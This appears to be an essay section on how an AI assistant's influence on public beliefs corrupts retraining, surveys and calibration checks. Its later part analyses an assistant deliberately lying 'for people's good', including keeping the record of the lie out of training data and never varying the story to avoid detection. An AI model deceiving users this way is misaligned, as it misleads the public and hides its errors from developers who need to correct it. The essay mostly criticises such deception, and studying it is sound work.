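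Some of this advantage comes from the assumptions. People who know nothing about a question start at zero instead of saying they don't know, so including them always pulls the answer down. The local systems also learn only from the well-informed town, but real developers often don't know who has first-hand evidence.

### Why the models reach different conclusions

Under repeated retraining with a stable signal, an assistant's error disappears as long as the assistant's influence is below 100%. In the lock-in model, an error can last forever. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the result depends on how fast the AI updates. The three models rest on different assumptions about what people know and how they listen.

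| | Retraining with a stable signal | Qiu and colleagues | Acemoglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| New independent evidence | Every round | Every round | Only at the start |
| Confidence | Not included | Adds up, including repeats | Not included |
| Weight people give the AI | Fixed share | Grows with the AI's confidence | Fixed share |
| Final belief | The independent evidence | The truth, or a value close to early errors | A weighted average of the original evidence |

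More frequent updating helps in the retraining model because each new survey brings in some independent evidence, so the updates remove the error sooner. It hurts in the two-town model, where there is no new evidence and each update only moves the AI further from the original evidence. Which model fits better depends on how often people encounter new evidence. They see the price of bread every week but rarely come across new evidence about a gene.

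The lock-in model also has new evidence in every round, but growing confidence can prevent correction by increasing the AI's influence. With retraining, the influence weight *w* stays fixed. In the lock-in model with trust weights of 0.2, the AI's share of people's beliefs rises to 99% by the tenth round, and the share left for their own evidence roughly halves with each further round. Hardt's analysis of retraining guarantees correction only if the independent shares add up to an unlimited total, and shares that keep halving have a finite total. With trust weights of 0.05, the AI's share levels off at about 29%, and the population learns the truth. The two models therefore give the same result at a given level of influence, but only the lock-in model lets that level change.

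How an assistant expresses confidence therefore matters. If it says "about 10 in 1,000" in the same tone every year, its influence may stay roughly constant. If it says the figure is now beyond doubt because thousands of patients agree, and people believe it more as a result, the situation is closer to lock-in.

Either side can prevent lock-in because the threshold depends on the product of the two trust weights. People can trust the AI less because it learned partly from them, or developers can give less weight to users' reports. If a million people each give the AI a trust weight of 0.5, the developers have to keep λ₁, the weight they give each report, below 2 in a million. A million reports together must then count for less than two reports taken at face value.

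Such a heavy discount wastes a lot of real evidence. In the example with trust weights of 0.05, the population had made 1,010 measurements after ten rounds, but the AI was only as confident as if it had seen 68. The discount prevents runaway confidence, but it applies equally to a patient who repeats what the assistant said and to one who has just had a blood test.

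## Why accuracy checks can pass while the belief is false

Before developers discount people's reports, they will want to know whether the assistant is wrong, and the obvious check is to compare its answers with new data. An AI's influence can make this comparison misleading in two ways. An assistant may correctly predict what people believe, and its developers may take this as proof of a fact that people's beliefs can't establish. Or a system's forecasts may match the outcomes they cause, although different forecasts would have been more accurate.

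### How much of an error a survey reveals

In the gene example, the assistant says that 60% of people carry the gene, while independent sources put the figure at 30%. Suppose that 30% is correct, so the assistant's error is 30 points. If the assistant says what it believes, a survey would show this gap between its belief and the public's average:

*b* − [*w* × *b* + (1 − *w*) × *s*] = (1 − *w*) × (*b* − *s*).

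The survey shows only a fraction 1 − *w* of the true error, because the assistant has already moved the respondents towards its own answer. If *w* is 0.5, they average 45, which is 15 points from the assistant's answer. If *w* is 0.9, they average 57, which is 3 points from it.

Suppose the developers survey 250 people, whose answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error is 25 ÷ √250, or about 1.6, so the 95% margin of error is about 3.1 points. A 15-point gap between the assistant and the public would be obvious, but a 3-point gap is within the margin. With a 3-point gap, slightly more than half of surveys this size would show no significant difference, and the developers would report that the assistant agrees with the public.

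The next table shows how large a survey has to be before its margin of error is as small as the gap.

| Influence weight *w* | Visible gap (points) | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | about 11 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | about 43 |
| 0.9 | 3 | about 270 |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | about 27,000 |
| 1 | 0 | no number is enough |

A larger survey measures the gap between the assistant and the public more precisely, but it doesn't measure the assistant's error. With 10,000 respondents, the margin falls to half a point, and the developers can be sure that the gap is about 3 points. If they conclude that the assistant is 3 points too high and correct it to 57, it will still be wrong by 27 points. Dividing the gap by 1 − *w* would give the full error of 30 points, but the developers can't learn *w* from the survey.

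The gap can also shrink without the assistant improving. Suppose the gap falls from 15 points one year to 3 the next. If *w* stayed at 0.5, the error fell from 30 points to 6. But if *w* rose to 0.9 because the assistant became more popular, the error is still 30 points.

The comparison can even make the worse of two assistants look more accurate. Suppose a little-known rival says 35%, and the influence weight among its users is 0.2. Its users' average estimate is 31%, 4 points from the rival's. The popular assistant is only 3 points from its own users' average, although its error is six times as large as the rival's.

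These calculations assume that people return to their independent sources every round. If they instead start from what they already believe, and *w* is 0.9, the assistant and the public both stay at 57 after the first round. No survey will then find a difference between them, although the assistant is still wrong by 27 points.

An assistant that knew its own influence could predict surveys even better. If a health agency asked it what the public would say about the gene, it could answer 57 and be exactly right. The survey is a fair test of that forecast, but the forecast's success is not evidence that the assistant knows about the gene.

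### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

The assistant's statements don't affect the gene, but they can affect how many people buy a product or withdraw their savings. When a forecast can affect the outcome, developers can check it against what actually happened and still misjudge how good it was.

Write *R*(θ, φ) for the average error of model θ on the data that result from deploying model φ. A model θ is

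- *performatively stable* if *R*(θ, θ) ≤ *R*(θ′, θ) for every available model θ′;
- *performatively optimal* if *R*(θ, θ) ≤ *R*(θ′, θ′) for every available model θ′.

A model θ is stable if no other model does better on the data that θ produced, and optimal if no other model does better when each is tested on the data it would itself produce. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) notes that most research has looked for stable models, and only a few papers have looked for optimal ones.

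Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a check for stability that fits the best model to current data and tests whether it beats the one in use. This check can reject an optimal model. Farina and Perdomo repeat an example from the 2020 paper in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most 0.5, and 0 if it is higher. A forecast of 0.5 leads to an outcome of 1 and a squared error of 0.25, the lowest possible. But every outcome in the resulting data is 1, so a rival that always forecast 1 would appear perfect. If the developers switched to it, the outcome would become 0 and the squared error would rise to 1, the worst possible.

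### A calibrated forecast with the worst score

Forecasters also check for *calibration*, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. It rains on 30% of the days when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Perdomo shows that when forecasts influence events, a forecaster can pass a wide range of calibration tests and still have almost the highest squared error any forecast could get.

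His example is abstract, but Merton's bank can make it concrete. Suppose an agency publishes a probability *p* that each of thousands of similar banks will fail within a year. Depositors react, making the actual chance of failure *p* + 0.01 if *p* is at most 0.5, and *p* − 0.01 if *p* is above 0.5. The banks therefore fail at almost exactly the rate the agency forecasts.

Score each forecast by its squared error, counting a failure as 1 and a survival as 0. If the actual chance of failure is *q*, the average squared error is

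*q* × (1 − *q*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term measures how unpredictable the failures are, and it is largest when *q* is one half. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. Here it is always 0.01², or 0.0001, so the agency's score depends almost entirely on how predictable its forecasts make the failures.

| Forecast *p* | Actual chance of failure *q* | Average squared error |
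|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.098 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.214 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.250 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.098 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.010 |

No single forecast is calibrated, because the failure rate always differs from the forecast by a percentage point. But suppose the agency flips a coin for each bank and publishes either 0.500 or 0.501. Banks given 0.500 fail 51% of the time, and banks given 0.501 fail 49.1% of the time. The average forecast and the overall failure rate are then both 50.05%. The average squared error is still about 0.25, although the agency could have reduced it to 0.01 by forecasting 0 or 1.

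Perdomo's calibration tests multiply each miss (the outcome minus the forecast) by a weight that depends on the forecast, then average the products. The agency passes if the average is close to zero. If the weight changes continuously with the forecast, it is almost the same at 0.500 as at 0.501, so misses of plus one point and minus one point nearly cancel. The agency can make the average as small as it likes by moving the two forecasts closer together.

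A test that checked each forecast separately would catch the agency, but it would need about 9,600 banks at each forecast to reduce the margin of error to one percentage point. A passage in Perdomo's introduction states the result for all bounded tests, but the proof covers only continuous ones.

The problem remains without this loophole. If the chance of failure in the example is instead 0.01 + 0.98 × *p*, with no jump, a forecast of 0.5 leads to a failure rate of exactly 0.5 and passes every calibration test, however strict. Its squared error is 0.25, the highest of any forecast, while forecasts of 0 and 1 still have an error of 0.01.

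In this smoother version, the only correct forecast therefore gets the worst score. Scoring rules normally reward a forecaster for reporting the true probability. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that most work on these rules assumes the forecast doesn't affect the event, and proves that the usual rules generally fail to reward correct forecasts when it does.

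Retraining can take the agency from the best score to the worst. If the agency in the original example starts by forecasting 0, one bank in 100 fails, so it raises its forecast to 0.01. This lowers the squared error on the data it already has from 0.0100 to 0.0099. But after the new forecast is published, two banks in 100 fail and the error is 0.0197. The agency then raises its forecast to 0.02, and so on. Each update slightly lowers the error on the latest data, but after 50 updates the forecast has reached 0.5 and the error is 0.25.

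Perdomo also explains why calibration leads to stability but not optimality. The outcomes that follow calibrated forecasts look as if they were drawn at random from the forecaster's own probabilities. On such data, no rival forecast can get a lower squared error, so the forecaster has no reason to change. An outsider who saw only these data might think that the forecaster was very good and had no influence on the outcomes.

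The forecast with the lowest squared error isn't necessarily desirable, either. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are equally accurate, but nearly all the banks survive after a forecast of 0, and nearly all fail after a forecast of 1.

The theorem doesn't show that a system can pass these tests while holding a false belief about the outcomes. When the agency says that about half the banks will fail, about half do. The theorem also shows only that such a bad position is possible, not how often real systems end up in one. In the gene example, it applies only to forecasts of what people will *say*, because those are the only outcomes that the assistant influences. A false belief about the gene comes from also treating what people say as a measurement of the gene.

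### Beliefs that fit everything observed

Neither the agency nor the assistant has data showing what would have happened if it had said something else. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) gives a general game-theoretic account of such situations. In a self-confirming equilibrium, every player makes the best choice given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are right about everything that happens during play but may be wrong about how the others would respond to a move that nobody makes. A Nash equilibrium is usually more demanding, because each player's choice must be the best reply to what the others would really do.

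(Pierpaolo Battigalli had independently introduced the same idea in 1987. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, later disproved one of the 1993 theorems, about when such an equilibrium has the same outcome as a Nash equilibrium, but this doesn't affect the definition.)

The rating agency might believe that about half the banks would fail whatever it published. All its evidence fits this belief because it has only published forecasts close to 0.5. But if it had published 0, only 1% would have failed. Similarly, the assistant's developers might believe that the public would put the share of gene carriers at about 57% whatever the assistant said. If people start each round from what they already believe, the evidence fits this belief exactly. If they keep returning to independent sources, the fit is only approximate, because a large survey still differs from the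 assistant's figure by 3 points.

Boeken and colleagues make a related distinction for *conditional forecasts*, which state what will happen under each of several possible actions. Suppose the assistant says that 10 in 1,000 patients will suffer liver damage if they take the medicine, and none will if they stop. Everyone stops, and nobody's liver is damaged. The forecast is *observationally correct* because it was right about what would happen under the action people took, but it isn't *counterfactually correct*, because only 2 in 1,000 would have suffered liver damage if they had taken the medicine.

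*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) gives an economic example that uses more data and in which the mistake is harder to spot. Two countries want foreign investment, and an international agency advises both to grant investors a monopoly. An investment is worth 3 units in total to the country and the investor under a monopoly, and 4 under competition. Occasionally one of the governments refuses to grant monopolies, and investors then put all their money into the other country. The agency's economists see that countries with monopolies get investment and countries without them get none, so they conclude that monopolies are necessary. But if both countries refused, investors would have nowhere better to go, so they would invest in both, and the total value would be higher. The economists never see this because the two governments never refuse at the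 same time.

Knowing why people act as they do can expose such a mistake without an experiment. If the agency knew that investors would still make a profit under competition, it could work out that they would still invest. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine developed a stricter version of the equilibrium, in which players use their knowledge of each other's payoffs in this way. Likewise, a developer who knew how patients decide which sources to trust could predict their answers to a message the assistant had never sent.

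Otherwise somebody has to try something new, and impatient players may never do so, because they would lose something now and benefit only later. Better data also help. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Formenti (2026) proves that more informative feedback leaves fewer self-confirming outcomes when players suspect that all their models may be wrong. Making the players more averse to uncertainty has no such consistent effect.

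*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) analyses learners who have a *misspecified* model, meaning that none of the explanations they consider is the true one. Their beliefs can remain wrong, and depend on their own actions, even if they keep experimenting. Suppose the developers have the assistant say 60 in one region and 40 in another, with *w* at 0.9. The surveys average 57 and 39. If the developers treat both as independent evidence, they will arrive at an estimate of 48, and repeating the experiment for years won't bring them any closer to 30. The same surveys show that a 20-point difference in the message produced an 18-point difference in the answers, but the developers can learn this only if they consider that the assistant might be influencing the answers.

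### Checks that still work

Developers can avoid these problems if they can measure a fact that beliefs don't affect. Instead of asking 250 people about the gene, they could test the DNA of 250 people chosen at random. About 30% would carry it, with a margin of error of about 6 points, so the assistant's answer of 60% would clearly be wrong. This result doesn't depend on the influence weight, so the tests would still give about 30% even if the assistant had convinced the whole country. A survey would then give 60%, even with a million respondents.

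The sample has to be random, since volunteers may include unusually many people with affected relatives. The medicine is harder to check than the gene, because if people stop taking it, there is nobody to observe. Some questions, such as why a strike began a century ago, have no equivalent of a DNA test. For these, developers often rely on reference answers from experts, which are an independent check only if the experts didn't get them from the assistant.

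Acting on a false belief can also reveal that it is false. Fudenberg and Levine (2009) give the example of a peasant who can either eat his seed corn or plant it, and a ruler who taxes the harvest. A low tax brings in 1 unit of corn and a high tax brings in 4. The ruler has promised to set the high tax only in wartime, which is half the time, so it is worth planting, and the ruler gets 2.5 units on average. An economist looks at the records, sees that high taxes bring in more, and recommends them every year. The peasant then stops planting, and revenue falls to zero.

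The economist's mistake was as serious as the mistake about monopolies, but it led the ruler to try the bad policy and see the result. The belief in monopolies prevented the trial that would have refuted it. For the same reason, a false reassurance about the medicine eventually shows up in hospital records, while a false alarm may not. Discovering a mistake by acting on it can still be slow and harmful. Fudenberg and Levine find that when decision-makers are patient enough to experiment, the mistakes people act on can do more harm than the ones that prevent a trial.

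The assistant's error is easier to catch when its messages push people away from its answer. Suppose people distrust the assistant so much that its answer about the gene moves them in the opposite direction, so its influence weight is negative. If *w* is −0.2, the average belief is −0.2 × 60 + 1.2 × 30 = 24, and the survey shows a gap of 36 points, more than the true error.

Self-defeating forecasts produce the same kind of visible mismatch. Rodemann and colleagues give the example of a navigation app that predicts a traffic jam. Drivers choose other routes, the jam doesn't form, and the company can see that the prediction failed.

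However, the mismatch doesn't show what went wrong. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads governments to impose social distancing, which keeps cases low. The forecast fails, but it may have been right about what would have happened without the distancing. If the forecasters retrain their model on the low numbers without recording the governments' response, the model may learn that the warning was unnecessary.

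## What changes when the influence is deliberate deception

An honest assistant tells people what it believes, so correcting its belief also corrects what it tells them. This no longer holds when the assistant deceives people. *Benevolent deception* means deliberately causing people to hold false beliefs for their own good.

Suppose again that 30% of people carry the gene and that independent sources report that figure. The assistant privately believes that 20% do, because it learned from a study that missed some carriers. It thinks people ignore any risk that sounds uncommon, so it tells everyone that 60% carry the gene, to get them to take a genetic test before using the medicine. With an influence weight of 0.9, the public's average belief is again 57%, and it stays there as long as the assistant keeps lying.

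What happens next depends on what the assistant's successor knows. If the developers train the successor on the survey, and nothing in its training shows that the old message was false, it will believe 57. If it also inherits the habit of saying 60, every later survey will average 57 too. A sincere assistant that started at 20 would instead drift up to 30.

| What each version tells people | Belief after one round | After ten rounds | Eventually |
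|---|---|---|---|
| What it believes | 21 | 26.5 | 30 |
| Always 60 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| 5 points more than it believes | 25.5 | 55.8 | 75 |

The milder lie in the last row, adding 5 points, ends up doing more damage than tripling the figure, because each version takes the previous exaggeration as fact and adds its own. The belief passes the correct figure in the second round and keeps rising. In the long run, it exceeds the independent evidence by the exaggeration times *w* ÷ (1 − *w*), which is 9 times the exaggeration when *w* is 0.9. When *w* is 0.5, the multiplier is only 1, and the belief settles at 35.

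A lie can also continue to have effects after the assistant stops lying. If a later version stops deceiving but still trusts the survey, it will sincerely say 57. The error then shrinks as an honest error would, but after ten more rounds the assistant still believes the figure is about 39.

### Subtracting the lie

The obvious reply is that a liar knows it lied. The assistant knows that it said 60, so it can remove the effect of that message before it learns anything from the survey:

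estimate of *s* = (survey average − *w* × *m*) ÷ (1 − *w*).

With the right weight, this gives (57 − 54) ÷ 0.1 = 30. The assistant would learn that its private belief of 20 was too low, and it could go on lying without misleading itself, but it would need to know the weight very precisely.

| Weight the assistant assumes | Its estimate of the independent evidence |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45 |
| 0.85 | 40 |
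| 0.9 | 30 |
| 0.925 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 0 |

Every row fits the survey perfectly, because one average can't determine two unknown numbers. The assistant may even choose the row that matches its own mistaken belief. If it assumes people would have said 20 without it, because it believes 20 itself, a survey average of 57 implies a weight of (57 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20) = 0.925. Putting 0.925 into the correction returns exactly 20, which would seem to confirm the assistant's belief but only repeats its assumption.

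The subtraction is much safer when the influence is weaker. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues implied a weight of 0.26 immediately after a conversation, which would make the survey average 37.8. If the assistant then assumed a weight of 0.16, its estimate would be 33.6, less than 4 points too high. When the true weight is 0.9, underestimating it by the same 0.1 makes the estimate 15 points too high.

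The assistant also has to know what message people took away, and it can deceive them without stating a number. Fullinwider's *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life* describes a doctor who has seen worrying early results. He truthfully tells the patient that the final results will arrive tomorrow, but his cheerful manner deceives the patient. An assistant could similarly deceive people by telling alarming stories about carriers. Suppose it thinks people came away believing 60, when they actually believed 58. The survey then averages 55.2, and subtracting 0.9 × 60 and dividing by the remaining 0.1 gives an estimate of 12. That estimate of the evidence is 18 points too low because the assistant was wrong about the message by 2 points.

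Even an assistant that knew both the weight and the message would face random error. Suppose people's answers vary with a standard deviation of 25 points, for reasons that the assistant's influence doesn't reduce, such as guessing or misreading the question. A survey of 250 people then has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The correction divides this by 0.1, so the estimate has a standard error of about 16 points, which is far too large to reveal a 10-point error. Reducing the margin of error to 10 points would take about 2,400 respondents, compared with about 24 if the assistant had no influence.

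This calculation depends on where the variation comes from. If the 25 points reflected differences in what people had independently learned, and everyone moved exactly nine tenths of the way towards 60, the answers would vary by only 2.5 points. Dividing by 0.1 would then restore the original variation, and the assistant would lose nothing. Real answers probably contain both kinds of variation.

### What lying adds to influence

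Honest influence of the same strength also weakens the signal. An honest assistant that believed 20 would say 20, and the survey would average 21, so its 10-point error would show up only as a 1-point gap. The lying assistant, if it knew its weight, would expect a survey average of 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 56 and would see 57, also a 1-point gap. Random error makes the two gaps equally hard to detect.

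Lying does more harm when the assistant misjudges its influence. Suppose both assistants use a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.9. The honest one estimates (21 − 16) ÷ 0.2 = 25, and the lying one estimates 45. The error is proportional to the distance between the message and the independent evidence, which is 10 points for the honest assistant and 30 for the liar. The honest assistant's distance shrinks because it says 25 in the next round. It then estimates 27.5, then 28.75, and so approaches the right answer despite the wrong weight. The liar keeps saying 60, so its estimate stays at 45.

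A liar also has a reason never to change its story. If an honest assistant lowers its answer by 3 points and the survey average falls by 2.7, the weight must be 0.9, though only a very large survey could show this. An assistant that says 60 every year gets no such clue, and if it said 60 to one person and 40 to another, they might compare notes. (An honest assistant whose belief has settled also repeats itself, but its developers can vary its answers or withhold them from some people without exposing a secret.)

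Subtraction also requires a record of the lie, which is dangerous to keep. If a file contains the instruction "tell them 60, although we think it is 20", a leak would end the deception. The liar is safest keeping the file out of any text that might be published or used for training, but then the assistant's successors may not see it either. Another company's model won't see it, and because it reads the same websites, it will have no reason to suspect a lie.

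The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* describes a paradox in deceiving yourself on purpose. You must know what you are doing to carry out the plan, but the plan fails if you know. A series of AI models avoids this paradox because the first model deliberately produces a falsehood that the second learns as true.

Finally, people can't correct reasons they never hear. If the assistant said that 20% carry the gene and cited its study, a geneticist could point out that the study had missed some carriers. But the assistant says 60%, so the geneticist only objects that this is too high. The assistant already agrees, and if it learns anything from the objection, it may become more confident in 20%.

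### Stories planted by intelligence agencies

Governments have faced a version of this problem, because intelligence agencies plant information as well as collect it. A document the CIA released in 2019 calls collecting and analysing information "basically passive" and contrasts it with covert political action, which tries to manipulate events. When one agency does both, its analysts may read material that its own operatives wrote.

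A U.S. Senate committee chaired by Frank Church examined the risk in the mid-1970s, and used the word "fallout" for propaganda the CIA had placed abroad that came back to the United States. A former senior official testified that British intelligence in the nineteenth century could plant an outrageous story in a local paper and be fairly sure that nobody else would hear of it. By the 1970s, he said, there was no way to guarantee that the Associated Press wouldn't pick up a striking article. In September 1970, during a propaganda campaign about Chile, a CIA summary listed seven Latin American cities that had reported further "replay" of its material, and noted that items had also appeared in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*.

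The committee thought the problem was probably worst where readers had few other sources. Outsiders could learn little about China in the 1960s, and the CIA subsidised or produced several books about it that were widely reviewed in the United States. At least once, a writer under contract to the CIA reviewed one of the agency's books in the *New York Times*. In 1974 and 1975 the agency also gave $170,000 a year towards the publications of a Vietnamese institution. The institution's magazine went to the office of every member of Congress while Congress was debating American involvement in Vietnam.

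The CIA worried most about "black propaganda", which appears to come from an unfriendly source. If its officers forged a letter from a foreign communist party, an American analyst who didn't know about the forgery might treat the letter as evidence of the party's plans. A CIA regulation therefore required the operations staff to notify analysts if a black operation might influence senior officials or affect intelligence estimates. The CIA also coordinated regularly with the State Department's intelligence bureau for the same reason, but nothing similar protected Congress or the public.

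The U.S. Senate committee's account of black propaganda shows that the agency recognised the danger and had a rule against it, but describes no case in which planted material fooled the analysts. The parallel with the assistant is still close, because in both cases somebody inside the organisation knows the message is false, and the people or programs interpreting the evidence may not.

The rule on notification is a simple form of subtraction. It should work well for a forged letter, which an analyst can set aside. It works less well if foreign politicians have read the letter and changed their minds, because the analyst then has to judge how much of what they say comes from the forgery. An assistant that learns from surveys always has this harder task, because it encounters the lie through its effect on other people's beliefs.

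### Central banks that hear their own forecasts

Central banks influence beliefs openly. They directly control only a very short-term interest rate, but mortgage costs depend on what people expect rates to be for years ahead, so many banks publish forecasts and inflation targets to guide those expectations. They also learn about the economy from market prices, which reflect the same expectations. In *Central Bank Transparency and the Signal Value of Prices*, Morris and Shin (2005) warn that a bank that has successfully shaped the market's beliefs "will see merely its own reflection" in those prices.

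Their model has the same form as the gene example. Each person combines the bank's public statement with private information, such as a shopkeeper's knowledge of her own costs. The bank then observes the average of what everyone does, with some random error. The weight on the bank's statement is

*w* = α ÷ (α + β × (1 − *r*)).

Here α is the precision of the bank's statement, β is the precision of each person's private information, and *r*, between 0 and 1, is how much people care about matching everyone else. If the two kinds of information are equally precise and nobody cares about matching others, *w* is 0.5. If *r* is 0.85, a value that Morris and Shin use for firms that watch their competitors' prices, *w* rises to 0.87.

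The bank knows what it said and subtracts it with the same formula the assistant would use. With a weight of 0.87, the subtraction multiplies the random error by about 7.7. Precision falls with the square of this number, so each observation is about one fifty-ninth as precise as it would be if the bank had stayed silent. The bank's overall knowledge suffers less, because it combines many observations over time. If β is 1, *r* is 0.85 and the random error has a variance of 0.1, the equations give a long-run precision of 0.92 for a silent bank and 0.51 for one that honestly publishes its estimates, where 1 is the highest precision possible.

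When a bank's forecasts improve, people give them more weight and their own observations less, so the bank learns less from its next observation. A deceptive assistant would have the same problem, since a long record of accurate answers would make people more likely to believe its lies.

Suppose a central bank wants inflation of 2%, relies entirely on other people's forecasts, and changes interest rates whenever those forecasts move away from 2%. If forecasters trust the bank to succeed, they will forecast 2% whatever they have noticed about the economy. The bank then sees no reason to act, inflation departs from 2%, and the forecasts are wrong. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, showed that strict targeting of private forecasts is typically inconsistent with a rational expectations equilibrium, in which people's forecasts make the best use of what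 they know. They concluded that private forecasts may be useful, but that a central bank ultimately needs its own explicit model of the economy.

Morris and Shin call their argument "conjectural and speculative", and it is hard to test. They cite research on five countries with official inflation targets, where long-run expectations had stopped following recent inflation. They argue that such steady expectations carry little information. In a comment published with the paper, the economist Christopher Sims gives a simpler explanation, which is that people correctly expected inflation to stay stable.

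In another comment, Benjamin Friedman points out that a central bank that credibly controls inflation can't learn much from forecasts of it, just as it can't learn from an interest rate it sets itself. He doubts secrecy would help. If the bank hid its target, people's expectations would mainly reflect their guesses about the target, and the bank would still learn little about the economy.

So central banks are a good parallel for strong influence but a poor one for deception. Their statements are on record, so a new governor or a rival forecaster can look up what the bank said and allow for it. A bank can also act to make its inflation forecast come true, but the assistant's statements won't change how many people carry the gene.

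### Citizens who hide their opinions

Rulers can lose touch with what people think without persuading anybody. Kuran (1989) argues that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak. He calls this *preference falsification*, and it makes the government appear unshakeable. But if a minor event makes the opposition look slightly larger, a few more people dare to join it. That encourages others, and support for the government may collapse.

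Kuran uses this to explain why the French Revolution of 1789, the Russian Revolution of February 1917 and the Iranian Revolution of 1978–79 surprised the world. Even committed opponents can be misled. Persuasion recounts that a few weeks before the February Revolution, Lenin told an audience that he would never see the great revolution. In 1989, the collapse of the East European governments surprised the protesters as well as the rulers.

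The ruler misjudges how many citizens would turn against him, and the more they fear him, the less he can learn by asking. Similarly, the lying assistant spoils its own evidence when it succeeds in deceiving people. However, citizens who hide an opinion still have it. If 70% oppose the government and only 10% admit it to a pollster, a secret ballot could still reveal the 70%. But answers in a secret ballot on the gene would average 57, because people believe what the assistant told them.

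A closer parallel would be a ruler whose propaganda works. If he convinces people that a failed harvest was good, even their private diaries will mislead him. People who are only afraid of him may still know that it failed.

Deception that works can still end suddenly. Suppose a newspaper reveals that the assistant made up the 60%, and people stop trusting the assistant altogether. The average belief falls from 57% to 30%, although nobody has learned anything new about the gene. A developer who saw only the surveys might conclude that new genetic evidence had come out.

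### Why deceivers misjudge their own lies

The philosopher Bok's *Lying* (1999, first published in 1978) has chapters on lies for the public good and on paternalistic lies. In Fullinwider's summary, she holds that there is a strong presumption against lying, although some lies are justified. It is hard to decide which ones, because people who plan a lie easily convince themselves that it serves a good cause, and the people they lie to hardly ever agree.

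Bok therefore proposes a test of publicity, under which a lie is justified only if a reasonable public would accept the reasons for it. Someone tempted to lie should first look for a truthful alternative and weigh the lie's effects, including on trust in general. They should then consult other people where they can, including people with very different commitments.

An assistant with good motives can still lack good evidence for the beliefs behind a lie. This is a problem even if, as a defender of AI deception might argue, Bok's argument is about human weakness and an assistant has no career or reputation to protect. The assistant lied about the gene because it believed that 20% carry it, that people would ignore a figure of 20%, and that a higher figure would do them good. The first belief is false, and the survey is unlikely to show this. The second may be false too, but the assistant can't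 find out while it never tells anyone 20%. Fudenberg and Levine's self-confirming equilibrium allows this kind of mistake, about what would follow from an action that nobody takes.

The third belief is easier to check, but the results may make the lie look more beneficial than it is. If more people take the genetic test, the assistant can count them. It is less likely to hear about someone who would have benefited from the medicine but was so frightened by the 60% that she never asked her doctor about it.

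Even someone who cared only about accuracy would find the publicity test useful here. To justify the lie to outsiders, the developers would have to tell them that the assistant believed 20% and explain why. A geneticist among those outsiders might then point out the missing carriers, which no member of the deceived public could do.

But the developers can't consult everybody, because the lie would stop working. Fullinwider explains that Bok's procedure calls for consulting a small, reasonably representative sample. If even that is impractical, the liar must imagine how reasonable people would respond. This last option is a weak safeguard because it relies on the liar's own judgement, which is what the procedure is meant to check.

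Fullinwider also discusses one of Bok's examples in which someone lies to learn something. A recruiter invents unflattering rumours about job candidates and mentions them to the candidates' referees, because she thinks she learns more from their reactions than from ordinary questions. A manager who hears such a rumour may deny it but still have some doubt, and may then promote someone else. The method can also spoil later evidence. If another recruiter calls the same manager a year later, the manager may sound hesitant about the candidate, and the second recruiter will take the hesitation as a judgement of the candidate's work.

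### When the deceiver knows better

The best defence of benevolent deception is that a well-informed deceiver doesn't need to learn from the public. Suppose the assistant has DNA test results from 2,000 randomly chosen people, showing that 30% carry the gene, with a margin of error of 2 points. It can tell the public for decades that the figure is 60% without misleading itself, because it has no reason to consult the survey.

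This defence answers the argument from the loop, but not Bok's moral objections. If a deceiver has good evidence that doesn't pass through public belief, and keeps it separate, the lie doesn't corrupt the deceiver's knowledge of that fact. But the separation has to last, because a successor that received both the tests and the survey, and gave them equal weight, would believe 43.5.

Morris and Shin consider the same defence for central banks. An all-knowing bank would have nothing to learn from the market and could tell people the truth. Even a bank with imperfect knowledge might be so much better informed than anyone else that it should push its view forcefully. They answer with an argument that the economist Friedrich von Hayek made against central planning in 1945. A planner may know more than any one person and still know less than all of them together. A shopkeeper can't match a central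 bank's forecasting department, but she knows her own small part of the economy best, and the combined knowledge of thousands of people like her may give a clearer picture than the bank has.

A rough calculation shows when Hayek's reply succeeds. Suppose the assistant's own evidence is typically off by 5 points and each person's independent estimate by 25. If people's errors are unrelated, the average of 25 people is as accurate as the assistant, and the average of 250 is typically off by only 1.6 points. Strong influence removes this advantage. If the influence has a weight of 0.9 and doesn't reduce the variation, correcting for it leaves the assistant with an error of about 16 points from the same 250 people, which is worse than its own evidence. But if the people share a mistake, asking more of them doesn't help, and the better-informed assistant may be right to ignore them.

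A deceiver also needs a continuing supply of outside evidence. The share of people who carry a gene changes slowly, so one good set of tests could last for many years. But the share who have an infection can change in weeks, so a deceiver who relied on last year's tests would soon need new ones. A successful lie could make new tests harder to get, because researchers may not bother to measure something that everyone thinks is already known, and an editor may assume that a result of 30% is a laboratory error. Something similar can happen in a newspaper contest that Morris and Shin describe, in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick. Once a famous judge has announced a choice, readers have little reason to study the photographs themselves.

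Superior evidence is also a reason to tell the truth, so an assistant with 2,000 DNA tests could publish them. In *Social Value of Public Information*, a reply to earlier work by Morris and Shin, Svensson (2006) argued that more public information is good except in very special circumstances. In Morris and Shin's original model, publishing does more good than harm whenever the public information is at least as precise as what individuals know privately. Morris and Shin respond that this can change when people's private errors are related, and that the model leaves out the effect on what the central bank can learn later.

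To justify saying 60% instead, a defender has to show that people would respond badly to the true figure. The DNA tests don't measure how people respond. The assistant would need evidence about how people behave when they hear 30%, which it can't get from people who have only ever heard 60%.

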